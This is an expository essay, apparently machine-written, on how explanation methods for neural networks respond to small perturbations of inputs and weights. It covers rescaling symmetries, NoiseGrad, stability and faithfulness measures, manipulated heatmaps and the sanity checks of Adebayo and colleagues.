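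The distance to a change of class, however, is much smaller in the rescaled network. In the original network, changing the class through the output weight alone requires lowering that weight from 1 to below 1/11, a step of 0.91. In the rescaled network, a step of 0.0091 is enough. A larger scaling factor would shrink the step further, so rescaling can bring the parameter-space distance arbitrarily close to zero without changing any prediction. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) states the principle that a quantity that changes when the function does not is a property of the chosen parameters, not of the function the network has learned. The distance to the boundary in input space avoids this problem because it depends only on the function.

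In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017), Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues used the same rescaling to challenge the popular idea that a network performs better on new data if its error stays low in a wide region around the trained weights. They proved that rescaling can give several measures of this width almost any value without changing the network's predictions on new data.

Adding noise to the weights has the same problem. If we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every weight, the class of $(1,2)$ practically never changes in the original one-unit network, but it changes in 18% of draws in the rescaled copy, because the noise there is as large as the output weight. Ordinary training steps are also affected. *Geometry of Optimization and Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) gives an example of two networks that differ only by rescaling but compute very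 different functions after one update.

Multiplicative noise avoids this problem. If we multiply the matching weights of both copies by the same random factors, the factors of 100 and 0.01 still cancel. The two noisy copies still compute the same function, so they have the same probability of changing class. Multiplicative noise therefore makes a stated noise level comparable across rescaled versions of a ReLU network, which no fixed amount of additive noise can do. This seems a better reason for the design of MetaQuantus than the one about variance.

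The protection covers rescaling only. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) warns that rescaling is only one way that different weights can give the same function. Batch normalisation brings a layer's outputs to a standard average and spread, so that layer's weights can be rescaled without a compensating change elsewhere, as *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) explains. This assumes that the network recomputes the average and spread after the rescaling, but many networks in use rely on stored values. The outgoing weights of a unit that never switches on can also take any value without changing the function. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) treats it as an open question when reordering and rescaling are the only changes that preserve the function.

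### Three kinds of agreement between the old and the new model

"The model still makes the same predictions" can mean that the old and new models agree at one input, on a test set, or everywhere. Definition 1 of Hedström and colleagues requires only agreement at one input, which places almost no limit on the explanation.

In the linear example, the gradient is $(3,4)$. A linear model with any other gradient $g$ gives the input $x=(1,2)$ the same score of 10 if we set its constant to $10-g\cdot x$. For $g=(-3,-4)$, which points in exactly the opposite direction, the constant is 21 and the score is $-3-8+21=10$. For a curved score function, we can add a term $v\cdot(x'-x)$, where $x'$ is the input to the function and $x$ is the one being explained. The term is zero at $x$, so the score there does not change, but it adds $v$ to the gradient. Matching the score at one input therefore leaves every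 component of the gradient free, and a 224×224 colour image has 150,528 of them.

The gradient can differ, but it won't necessarily. Multiplicative noise of 0.001 changes each slope of the linear classifier by about 0.1%. In a ReLU network, the slopes can jump when a unit switches on or off, but a small change in the weights will usually switch few units. With noise of 2, the weight on the first feature changes sign in about a quarter of the draws that leave the class of $(1,2)$ unchanged. All of these are minor perturbations by Definition 1.

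Agreement on a test set, if it means the same prediction for every input, is a much stronger condition than the usual requirement of similar accuracy. If one model is right on 90% of the inputs and another on 86%, they may disagree on as few as 4% or as many as 24%, depending on how many mistakes they share.

Two models can give identical scores on every test input and still have different explanations. Suppose that the second feature is twice the first in all the test data. The weights $(3,4)$ and $(11,0)$, with the same constant of $-1$, then both give a score of $11x_1-1$ on every test input. For $(1,2)$, input times gradient is $(3,8)$ with the first set of weights and $(11,0)$ with the second. The first model relies mostly on the second feature, which the other model ignores, but testing on such data can't reveal this difference. The same problem occurs in images wherever some pixels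 never vary. If every picture of a digit has a black border, a linear classifier's weights on the border pixels could take any value without affecting the scores.

Someone could use this freedom to alter a model so that its explanations look harmless. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue more broadly that the geometric ambiguity of such explanations lets the provider pick whichever explanation suits them.

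If two classifiers give the same score for every input, their gradients are also the same. Agreeing only on the class of every input does not guarantee this. For example, multiplying the linear classifier's score by $1+x_1^2$ leaves every input's class unchanged, because the factor is always positive. But the gradient at $(1,2)$ becomes $2\times(3,4)+10\times(2,0)=(26,8)$, so the first feature now looks more important than the second. Dinh and colleagues use the stricter condition, calling two weight settings "observationally equivalent" if they give the same output for every input. The gradient, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients are then identical, because they depend only on the function. Methods that also use a network's inner layers are not generally guaranteed to give identical results.

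Reordering and rescaling guarantee that the original and changed models agree on every input, which testing inputs one at a time cannot establish. They also leave the calculation the same, apart from the labels and scale of its intermediate results. This makes them a useful control, because Ju and colleagues' objection that a model may reach the same answer by different reasoning does not apply. If an explanation changes after such a perturbation, the explanation method is at fault.

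### NoiseGrad and its noise level

The weight noise in MetaQuantus comes from *NoiseGrad* (Bykov, Hedström and colleagues, 2021), a method for producing explanations. NoiseGrad builds on SmoothGrad, an older technique that adds noise to the input many times and averages the resulting explanations. SmoothGrad works best with noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, which Bykov and colleagues found is enough to move inputs across the decision boundary and lower accuracy considerably. They guessed that this is partly why SmoothGrad works, since the slopes are steepest near the boundary.

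If so, one might as well leave the input alone and bring the boundary to it. NoiseGrad makes $M$ noisy copies of the network by multiplying its weights by random numbers with a mean of 1, explains the same input with each copy, and averages:

$$E_{NG}(x)=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}E\big(x,f(\cdot\,;\theta\cdot\eta_i)\big),\qquad \eta_i\sim\mathcal N(1,\sigma^2 I).$$

The hope is that the boundary lies close to the input in some of the copies and gives a stronger signal. Bykov and colleagues found that ten copies were enough.

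The NoiseGrad experiments used 256 images of digits pasted onto small photographs, with gradients as the basic explanation. The share of the most important pixels that fell inside a box around the digit rose from 0.73 for the plain gradient to 0.83 with either SmoothGrad or NoiseGrad. A faithfulness score rose from 0.341 to 0.347 with SmoothGrad and 0.364 with NoiseGrad, small gains compared with its spread of about 0.15 between images. These results fit the idea about the boundary, but averaging also removes random fluctuations from the gradient, and the comparison does not separate the two effects. The scores come from the kind of metric that MetaQuantus was later built to test.

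To choose the noise level, Bykov and colleagues increase $\sigma$ until accuracy has lost about 5% of its lead over chance. In symbols, they aim for

$$AD(\sigma)=1-\frac{ACC(\sigma)-ACC(\infty)}{ACC(0)-ACC(\infty)}\approx0.05,$$

where $ACC(\sigma)$ is the accuracy at noise level $\sigma$ and $ACC(\infty)$ is the accuracy of guessing. A network that is right on 90% of images from ten equally common classes has a lead of 80 points, so the rule allows a loss of 4 points, to 86%. In their experiments, the localisation of the explanations improved up to roughly this point and then got worse. For the digit images the rule gave a $\sigma$ between 0.2 and 0.4, far above the "minor" setting in MetaQuantus and far below the "disruptive" one.

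The 5% rule limits the loss of accuracy on a data set but not the effect on any single input, so it can't be used to produce minor perturbations. This isn't a problem for NoiseGrad, because the method relies on the boundary coming close to some inputs, and the boundary may well cross them. In the linear example, noise with $\sigma=0.3$ changes the class of $(1,2)$ in about one draw in 20,000, but it changes the class of $(0.1,\,0.2)$, which has a score of only 0.1, in 40% of draws.

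## What should an explanation do when the prediction stays the same?

Most researchers say the explanation should stay about the same too, a requirement they call stability or robustness. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola gave two reasons for it in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*. An explanation should apply to nearby inputs, so it should be roughly constant across them. People may also want to use a simple explanation instead of the complex model to predict the effect of a slight change to the input, which works only if the explanation still holds after the change.

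Both reasons concern what users need from an explanation, and neither answers Ju and colleagues' objection that the model may reach the same class by different reasoning.

### Measuring stability

Write $e(x)$ for the attribution vector of an input $x$. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measure stability with the local Lipschitz estimate, the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input:

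$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\frac{\|e(x)-e(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}.$$

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, drop the division and take the largest change within a radius $r$, which they call max-sensitivity:

$$\text{SENS}_{\max}(x,r)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\|e(x')-e(x)\|.$$

For the same radius, max-sensitivity is never more than $r$ times the Lipschitz estimate. Lower values mean a more stable explanation on both measures.

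For the linear classifier with weights $(3,4)$, the gradient of the score is $(3,4)$ everywhere, so its Lipschitz estimate and max-sensitivity are both zero. Input times gradient is $(3x_1,4x_2)$. It changes by four times the length of a step along $x_2$, so its Lipschitz estimate is 4 and its max-sensitivity at $r=0.1$ is 0.4. Both attributions describe the classifier correctly, so the higher values do not indicate a fault. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns that neither measure makes it easy to compare explanation methods, because the methods' attributions can have very different ranges.

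Nobody can check every input within the radius, so researchers search or sample, and the true maximum may be higher than the one they report. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed their search 200 evaluations per input, or 40 for the slowest methods, while Yeh and colleagues used random samples. Researchers still use max-sensitivity. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) reports it next to the average change, because an acceptable average can hide a single large deviation.

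### Which measures require the same class?

Neither formula requires the predicted class to stay the same. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say the change should be too subtle to alter the prediction much, but their formula and max-sensitivity both take the maximum over every input within the radius.

The omission matters near the decision boundary. Suppose we explain whichever class the linear classifier predicts. The gradient is then $(3,4)$ on one side of the boundary and $(-3,-4)$ on the other, a difference of length 10. The input $(1,2)$ is a distance of 2 from the boundary, so its max-sensitivity is 0 at a radius of 1.9 and 10 at a radius of 2.1. If we allow only inputs with the same predicted class, its max-sensitivity is 0 at every radius.

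Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, write this condition into every formula. They even include it in their version of the local Lipschitz estimate, which they credit to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, although the original lacks it. They then propose three measures of the form

$$\max_{x'\in\mathcal N_x,\ \hat y_{x'}=\hat y_x}\ \frac{\left\|\dfrac{e(x)-e(x')}{e(x)}\right\|}{\max(\Delta,\epsilon_{\min})},$$

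where $\mathcal N_x$ is a set of inputs close to $x$, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The numerator is the percentage change in the explanation, feature by feature. The three measures differ only in $\Delta$, the change they compare it with.

| Measure | What the change in the explanation is compared with | Same class required? |
|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz estimate | Distance between the inputs | Not in the original |
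| Max-sensitivity | Nothing, but the radius is fixed | No |
| Relative Input Stability | Percentage change in the input | Yes |
| Relative Representation Stability | Percentage change in a hidden layer's outputs | Yes |
| Relative Output Stability | Change in the class scores | Yes |

Measuring changes as percentages makes explanation methods easier to compare. In the linear example, each input-times-gradient attribution changes by the same percentage as its feature, so its Relative Input Stability is 1 whatever the weights are. *From Movements to Metrics* (2024), which evaluates explanations for networks that recognise human activities from skeleton data, uses all three measures and keeps the condition that the prediction stays the same.

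Agarwal and colleagues include the hidden layer because a network can predict the same class through different internal computations. They trained a small network on two-dimensional data and moved some of its inputs slightly. Every moved input kept its predicted class, but for some of them the hidden layer's outputs resembled those of the other class. They argue that the explanation should change in these cases, which the condition on the class does not exclude.

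They also tested six explanation methods and a random control on three data sets about credit, bail and income, with 50 perturbations for each of 100 inputs. SmoothGrad was the most stable, but no method was completely stable.

### How much do explanations change in practice?

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added random Gaussian noise to a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard image collection. The probability of the predicted class barely changed, but the explanations varied considerably. The largest changes came from LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's predictions on altered copies of the input, and from occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the prediction changes. They also tested a larger network on a photograph of a dog, this time searching for an alteration that would change the explanation. The altered photograph looked the same to the eye and the network's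 confidence went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the gradient heatmap was very different.

Ghorbani and colleagues tested three attribution methods on 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. When they randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8, on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 255, an average of less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. Two unrelated heatmaps of a 224 by 224 pixel picture would share about 2% of their top 1,000. Perturbations designed to change the heatmap had much larger effects. The classifier gave every perturbed image its original label. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb.

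The overlap figure may overstate how harmful random noise looks to a viewer. Ghorbani and colleagues also measured how far the heatmap's centre moved, and this measure best matched people's impression of change. By this measure, random noise changed the overall shape of the heatmaps little, although it rearranged the important pixels locally.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that someone can alter an image to produce a heatmap of their choice. For example, they changed a picture of a dog imperceptibly so that its heatmap resembled the one for a picture of a cat. This worked for six explanation methods, with 100 images for each. Every image kept its class, and all the network's outputs stayed nearly the same. These changes would therefore still count as minor perturbations under a stricter definition that also required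 nearly the same confidence.

More recent networks have the same problem. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *eXIAA*, blended faint traces of another class into ImageNet photographs, without access to the network's weights. They compared the effect with that of Gaussian noise on ResNet-18, an older convolutional network, and on ViT-B16, a vision transformer. The table gives the results at one moderate setting for DeepLIFT SHAP, an attribution method that compares the input with several baselines. A change of 100% means that the differences between the two heatmaps add up to as much as the original heatmap.

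| Network | Perturbation | Change in explanation | Average change in confidence (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Designed | 52.8% | 2.33 |
| ResNet-18 | Gaussian noise | 49.9% | 0.93 |
| ViT-B16 | Designed | 109.3% | 2.41 |
| ViT-B16 | Gaussian noise | 56.3% | 0.46 |

On ResNet-18, the designed perturbation did barely more damage than noise, and at the weakest settings it did less. The transformer's confidence changed less than ResNet-18's under noise, but its explanations changed more under both kinds of perturbation. A stable prediction is therefore not evidence of a stable explanation. Pesce and colleagues report the average change in confidence but not how many images changed class, so a few of these perturbations may have been disruptive.

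Ghorbani and colleagues give a geometric reason why one kind of stability can occur without the other. For 1,000 small colour images, they compared the direction that changes the class score fastest with the direction that changes the heatmap fastest, and found that the two can be at right angles. This suggests that the two directions are largely unrelated, since unrelated directions in high dimensions are nearly at right angles.

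### A faithful explanation that turns by 90 degrees

Suppose a lender looks at two credit scores and uses only the higher one. The classifier is

$$f(x)=\max(x_1,x_2)-1,$$

and the lender grants the loan if $f(x)$ is positive. One applicant has scores of $(2.01,\,2.00)$ and another has $(2.00,\,2.01)$. The step between them has a length of $\sqrt{0.01^2+0.01^2}\approx0.014$. Both have $f(x)=1.01$ and both get the loan. Neither is anywhere near a refusal: both scores would have to fall to 1, which puts the boundary about $\sqrt{1.01^2+1^2}\approx1.42$ away, a hundred times the length of the step.

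For the first applicant, the gradient is $(1,0)$, because only the first score affects the result. For the second, it is $(0,1)$. The explanation turns by 90 degrees, a change of length $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, so the Lipschitz ratio is $1.41/0.014=100$. We can make this ratio as large as we like by bringing the two scores closer together, while max-sensitivity stays at 1.41.

Other attributions behave the same way. Input times gradient goes from $(2.01,\,0)$ to $(0,\,2.01)$. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gives the same values, because the higher score stays higher along the whole path from the baseline.

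All of these explanations are correct. For the first applicant, lowering the second score by 0.005 doesn't change $f(x)$, and lowering the first score by 0.005 lowers $f(x)$ by 0.005, as the gradient $(1,0)$ predicts. If the explanation stayed at $(1,0)$ for the second applicant, it would be stable but wrong.

The same difficulty arises with another definition of stability, quoted in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026), which says that an explanation should change little when only unimportant features vary slightly. The first applicant's second score is unimportant by any of these attributions, but raising it from 2.00 to 2.02 makes it the only score that counts.

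### Curvature

In the lender's classifier, all inputs with the same value of $f$ lie on a contour with a right-angled corner. The gradient is perpendicular to the contour, so it turns when the contour turns. Dombrowski and colleagues explain the instability of neural networks' heatmaps in the same way. A step of 0.01 along a circular contour turns the gradient by about half a degree if the circle's radius is 1, and by 57 degrees if the radius is 0.01.

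Their theorem makes this precise for networks with the softplus activation, $\frac1\beta\ln(1+e^{\beta z})$, a smooth version of ReLU that becomes sharper as $\beta$ grows. Let $n(x)$ be the gradient scaled to length 1. For two nearby inputs $p$ and $q$ on the same contour,

$$\|n(p)-n(q)\|\le|\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p,q)\le\beta C\,d(p,q),$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature in the neighbourhood, $d$ is the length of the shortest path along the contour, and $C$ depends on the weights. A ReLU network is the limit of ever larger $\beta$, where the bound becomes infinite. Its contours consist of flat pieces that meet at creases, like the lender's corner.

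This seems to conflict with Fawzi and colleagues' finding that decision boundaries look almost flat. Both can be true, since a surface with many tiny creases may look flat from a distance. The two findings also concern different surfaces, because the decision boundary is only one contour and may be far from the input.

The theorem is a reason to compute the explanation with softplus in place of ReLU. We can write the lender's rule as $x_2+\max(0,\,x_1-x_2)-1$ and replace the ReLU by a softplus with $\beta=10$. The gradient then turns by 6 degrees, from $(0.525,\,0.475)$ to $(0.475,\,0.525)$, compared with 90 degrees for ReLU. On real networks, this smoothing largely restored the original heatmaps of manipulated images. But the smoothed explanation describes a slightly different function from the one used to make the decision.

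One can instead make the network itself smoother. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with softplus activations and penalties on large weights and curvature. They then added Gaussian noise to the images, with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range, and measured the correlation between the heatmaps before and after. The last two methods in the table use special rules to pass importance backwards through the network.

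| Explanation method | Ordinary network | Smoother network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Input times gradient | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Layer-wise Relevance Propagation | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The gradient's heatmaps went from inconsistent (below 0.4) to consistent (above 0.6) by Huang and colleagues' rule of thumb. However, the averages may include some disruptive perturbations, because the researchers chose a range of noise that lowered accuracy only mildly and did not check whether each image kept its predicted class.

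### Faulty explanation or faithful report?

An explanation that changes while the prediction stays the same may be faulty, or it may faithfully reflect a change in the model's behaviour. Ghorbani and colleagues defend their gradient heatmaps as faithful, arguing that each is correct for its own input and that the fragility is in the network.

The results for smoother networks support this view. Both columns of the table use the same explanation methods, so the gain must come from the network. The differences between methods are harder to interpret. On the ordinary network, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation scored 0.91 and the gradient scored 0.32. The higher score could mean that the method ignores irrelevant creases or that it responds too little to the model. Dombrowski and colleagues mention that many methods in this family fail the randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues.

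Stability alone can't settle the matter, because an explanation that is the same for every input gets a perfect score. Yeh and colleagues point this out and propose measuring faithfulness alongside it. Their infidelity score takes random changes $I$ to the input and compares the effect that the attribution $e$ predicts with the actual effect:

$$\text{INFD}(e,f,x)=\mathbb E_I\Big[\big(I\cdot e-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big].$$

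A perfect explanation has an infidelity of zero. Take the first loan applicant, and let $I$ be Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each credit score. The gradient $(1,0)$ has an infidelity of 0.0089. Averaging the gradient over noise of the same size, as SmoothGrad does, gives $(0.53,\,0.47)$, which has an infidelity of 0.0045. The smoothed attribution is also far more stable, with a Lipschitz ratio of 5.6 for the two applicants instead of 100. But with a standard deviation of 0.001, the gradient is nearly perfect and has a lower infidelity than the smoothed attribution, because the second score almost never overtakes the first.

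The example agrees with Yeh and colleagues' more general finding that moderate smoothing can improve both stability and faithfulness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes that the tension is between faithfulness at one point and average faithfulness over its neighbourhood, and that stability and faithfulness are not strictly opposed. Whether the gradient or its smoothed version is the better explanation therefore depends on how large a change the user has in mind.

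### Did the model's computation change?

Comparing the network's hidden layers before and after the perturbation is a more direct test, and Relative Representation Stability is based on this comparison. For example, a network with two hidden ReLU units, $\max(0,x_2)$ and $\max(0,x_1-x_2)$, computes the lender's rule exactly for positive scores. Between the first applicant and the second, the input changes by only 0.7% in total, but the second unit goes from 0.01 to 0, a change of 100%. The explanation changed far more than the input did, but about as much as one would expect from the change in the hidden layer.

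Relative Output Stability leads to the opposite conclusion. The network's output is exactly the same for both applicants, so the measure divides by $\epsilon_{\min}$ and returns a huge number. The percentage change in the gradient is also undefined, since one attribution starts at zero. An identical output is therefore weak evidence that the computation stayed the same.

Stronger evidence comes from changes that provably preserve the computation, such as reordering a layer's units. In a related test described by Dombrowski and colleagues, earlier researchers added a constant to the input and adjusted the first layer's biases to cancel it. The outputs stayed exactly the same, but some explanation methods then gave importance to the shifted pixels.

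In the linear example, adding 10 to both features turns $(1,2)$ into $(11,12)$, and lowering the constant from $-1$ to $-71$ keeps the score at 10. The gradient is also still $(3,4)$, so the model cannot be the reason input times gradient changes from $(3,8)$ to $(33,48)$. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros changes in the same way, but moving the baseline to $(10,10)$ along with the data restores $(3,8)$. The change therefore comes from treating zero as neutral after the shift has changed what zero means.

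### Altered weights with nearly the same accuracy

In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) retrained three ImageNet networks to produce misleading heatmaps, without changing the images. Some of the altered networks produced heatmaps that highlighted the picture's border, and in others the heatmap for an elephant highlighted a fire engine. On new images, the heatmaps from the targeted explanation method usually changed as intended, although swapping the heatmaps for two objects failed on one of the three networks. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points.

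At the largest drop, from 76.1% to 73.0%, the change was disruptive for at least 3% of images. Even where the predicted class stayed the same, the altered network may have worked differently, and a changed heatmap could accurately reflect that difference.

Heo and colleagues tested this possibility on one altered network, using 10,000 images. They altered parts of each image in order of importance and tracked how the prediction changed. When they took the order from the original heatmap, the original and altered networks' predictions changed almost identically, which suggests that both networks relied on similar parts of the image. When they took the order from the altered network's own heatmap, the prediction changed less than when they picked parts at random, so they concluded that this heatmap was wrong.

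The conclusion holds if the heatmap is meant to show which parts of the image the prediction depends on. But Grad-CAM, the method tested, builds its heatmaps from gradients inside the network, and the retraining may have changed those gradients. In that case, the heatmap correctly reflects the gradients but still misleads anyone who uses it to judge which parts of the image the prediction depends on.

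For a user, a faithful but unstable explanation can be as much of a problem as a faulty one. Ghorbani and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses a heatmap to choose where to take a biopsy, when the heatmap for an almost identical scan would highlight a different place. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that the right amount of stability depends on the purpose. Someone debugging a model needs an exact account of what influenced the output, including any background noise the model picked up. Someone who wants to understand the phenomenon behind the data needs to know which features the model uses consistently across similar inputs, so the explanation may have to be more stable than the model. The lender's engineer should see $(1,0)$, since only the first score determined this applicant's result. The applicant would learn more from being told that either score would have been enough.

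## What should an explanation do when the prediction changes?

*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) defines an explanation method as one that determines why a network selected a particular label. By this definition, a new prediction seems to need a new explanation. If a small edit makes a malware detector relabel a program as harmless, the reasons for calling it harmful don't explain the new label. But the model may still use its features in the same way on both sides of the decision boundary, and in that case some explanations should stay the same.

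### A linear classifier on both sides of the boundary

Crossing the boundary leaves the gradient of a linear classifier's score unchanged, as the example of the refused loan applicant showed, but it changes input times gradient. The classifier with weights $(3,4)$ and constant $-1$ gives the input $(1,2)$ a score of 10. A step of length 2.1 straight towards the boundary leads to $(-0.26,\,0.32)$, where the score is $-0.5$, and the attributions go from $(3,8)$ to $(-0.78,\,1.28)$. This change is correct because the first feature used to add 3 to the score and now subtracts 0.78.

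Even input times gradient can keep its pattern when the class changes. If we multiply both features by 0.05, as if dimming an image, the score falls to $-0.45$ and the attributions become $(0.15,\,0.40)$, a twentieth of what they were. Software that scales every heatmap to its own brightest pixel would show the same heatmap both times. The change is visible only in the sum of the attributions, which has fallen from 11 to 0.55 and must exceed 1 to outweigh the constant.

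Huang and colleagues cite an earlier measure called consistency, which they describe as the probability that inputs with the same explanation also have the same predicted class. In the linear example, every input has the gradient $(3,4)$, so if the inputs are split evenly between the classes, the gradient doesn't help to predict the class. Input times gradient does much better, because the sum of its entries determines the score. The gradient still describes the slopes faithfully, so its failure to change is a flaw only if it was meant to explain the decision itself.

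### Which class does the heatmap explain?

A classifier with several classes has a separate score for each, so someone has to choose which score to explain. Suppose the score for "dog" is $3x_1+x_2$ and the score for "wolf" is $x_1+2x_2$. The input $(2,1)$ gets 7 for dog and 4 for wolf, while $(1,3)$ gets 6 for dog and 7 for wolf. Moving from the first input to the second changes the prediction from dog to wolf. There are at least three reasonable gradients to compare:

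| What the gradient explains | At $(2,1)$, a dog | At $(1,3)$, a wolf |
|---|---|---|
| The score for dog | $(3,1)$ | $(3,1)$ |
| The score of the predicted class | $(3,1)$ | $(1,2)$ |
| The predicted class's lead over the other | $(2,-1)$ | $(-2,1)$ |

The model has not changed, but the explanation stays the same, changes or reverses depending on the question. The rows can also give conflicting results for a single feature. At $(1,3)$, raising the first feature raises the wolf score but makes the wolf prediction less secure, because the dog score rises faster.

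Explaining a probability instead of a score introduces another difference. With two classes, the usual conversion turns a score $s$ into the probability $p=1/(1+e^{-s})$, whose gradient is $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of the score. In the linear example, moving from a score of 10 to one of $-0.5$ makes this gradient about 5,000 times longer but leaves its direction unchanged, so a correlation between the two heatmaps would not reflect this change.

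When testing an explanation method, it makes sense to explain the same class before and after the perturbation. Otherwise, the heatmap may change only because it explains a different class. When Hedström and colleagues compare an explanation's score before and after a disruptive perturbation, they explain the originally predicted class both times. A rejected loan applicant, however, wants an explanation of the new decision.

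### Misclassified images with unchanged heatmaps

In *SAFARI*, Huang and colleagues searched for images whose explanations changed while the predicted class stayed the same. They also searched for the opposite failure, in which the network misclassified an image but its heatmap still resembled the original one. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects, recombines and alters the most promising candidates. It first favoured images close to being misclassified. Once more than half the candidates were misclassified, it favoured those whose heatmaps best matched the original.

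They also estimated how often such images occur among random changes of limited size. These images are too rare to count directly, so they used subset simulation, which expresses a tiny probability as a product of larger ones. For example, five successive steps with a probability of 0.1 each give 0.00001. In one comparison on MNIST, this method needed 27,500 samples, while plain sampling would have needed over a trillion.

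The table gives the averages over 100 images for ordinarily trained networks. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs. Huang and colleagues report the probabilities as average logarithms, converted here to powers of ten.

| Data set | Highest heatmap correlation found after a change of class | Probability of a change of class | Probability of a change of class with a correlation above 0.6 |
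|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.93 | $3\times10^{-11}$ | $2\times10^{-14}$ |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | $2\times10^{-14}$ | $9\times10^{-32}$ |
| CelebA | 0.86 | $1\times10^{-6}$ | $2\times10^{-31}$ |

A deliberate search can therefore find misclassified images with heatmaps very close to the original. Few random changes alter the class, and of those that do, only about one in a thousand preserves the explanation by this standard on MNIST, and practically none do on the other data sets. So a typical change of class does bring a new explanation, as expected. Some of the difference may come from the choice of class, however, because the definition of a preserved explanation does not specify which class the two heatmaps explain.

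In tests on MNIST, all the explanation methods responded about equally badly to a change of class, though Layer-wise Relevance Propagation did slightly better. Integrated Gradients and DeepLift, which compares the input with a reference input, had been the most stable while the class stayed the same, but were vulnerable when it changed. Huang and colleagues suggest that most images near the original have similar heatmaps, so a method that averages over several points tends to keep producing the same heatmap. If so, the averaging that protects an explanation from irrelevant noise also makes it less responsive to a real change.

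Such images are dangerous whether or not the explanation is faithful, because an attacker could change the prediction while an analyst who checks the heatmap sees nothing unusual. But the high correlation doesn't prove that the explanation method has failed, since the dimmed input in the linear example has a heatmap that is perfectly correlated and also correct.

### The model parameter randomisation test

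Changing the weights can also alter the class without altering any attribution. Suppose the bank raises its threshold for a loan from 10 to 12. The applicant who scores 11 is now refused, but the gradient is still $(2,1)$ and input times gradient is still $(8,3)$. Neither attribution includes the threshold, because it isn't part of any feature.

The best-known test of this kind makes a far more drastic change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that an explanation can't help anyone debug a model if it doesn't depend on what the model has learned. Their model parameter randomisation test works as follows:

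1. Compute the heatmap for an image and a chosen class with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers, as if training had never happened, and compute the heatmap again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random. For Inception v3, an ImageNet network, this took 17 stages.
4. Compare the heatmap from each stage with the original.

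This is the cascading version. In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others as trained, to find out which layers an explanation depends on.

They used four similarity measures. Two are Spearman rank correlations, which compare how the heatmaps rank the pixels, one with the signs of the attributions and one without. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the heatmaps patch by patch, and the fourth measure compares the directions of their edges. Adebayo and colleagues checked that all four are close to zero when one of the heatmaps is random noise.

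| Explanation method | What happened as the weights became random | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The heatmap changed substantially | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | The heatmap changed substantially | Pass |
| Input times gradient, Integrated Gradients | The signs changed almost at once, but the object stayed visible | Mixed |
| Guided Backpropagation | The heatmap hardly changed | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | The heatmap hardly changed | Fail |

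Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero as it works back through each ReLU. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies Guided Backpropagation's result by a Grad-CAM heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues used Guided Backpropagation on a network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. For one X-ray, the heatmap was virtually indistinguishable from the one for a completely random network.

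Both heatmaps looked plausible because they traced the edges in the picture, which an edge detector can do without any model. To see why a random network's heatmap might trace edges, Adebayo and colleagues analysed a single layer that slides one small filter over the image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which ReLUs around it are switched on. In a uniform area, the same pattern of ReLUs is on around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern changes and the gradient changes with it, so edges show up whatever the filter's weights are.

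A companion test used a second network, trained on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The gradient and Grad-CAM explanations again changed, but Guided Backpropagation still gave positive importance to most of a handwritten digit. Unlike a network with random weights, this one had learned something, though nothing that helped it classify new images.

### Signs, black pixels and brightness

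The mixed result for Integrated Gradients came out of a dispute. Adebayo and colleagues claimed in an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. In *A Note about* that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced the similarity for Integrated Gradients on MNIST to two choices in the analysis.

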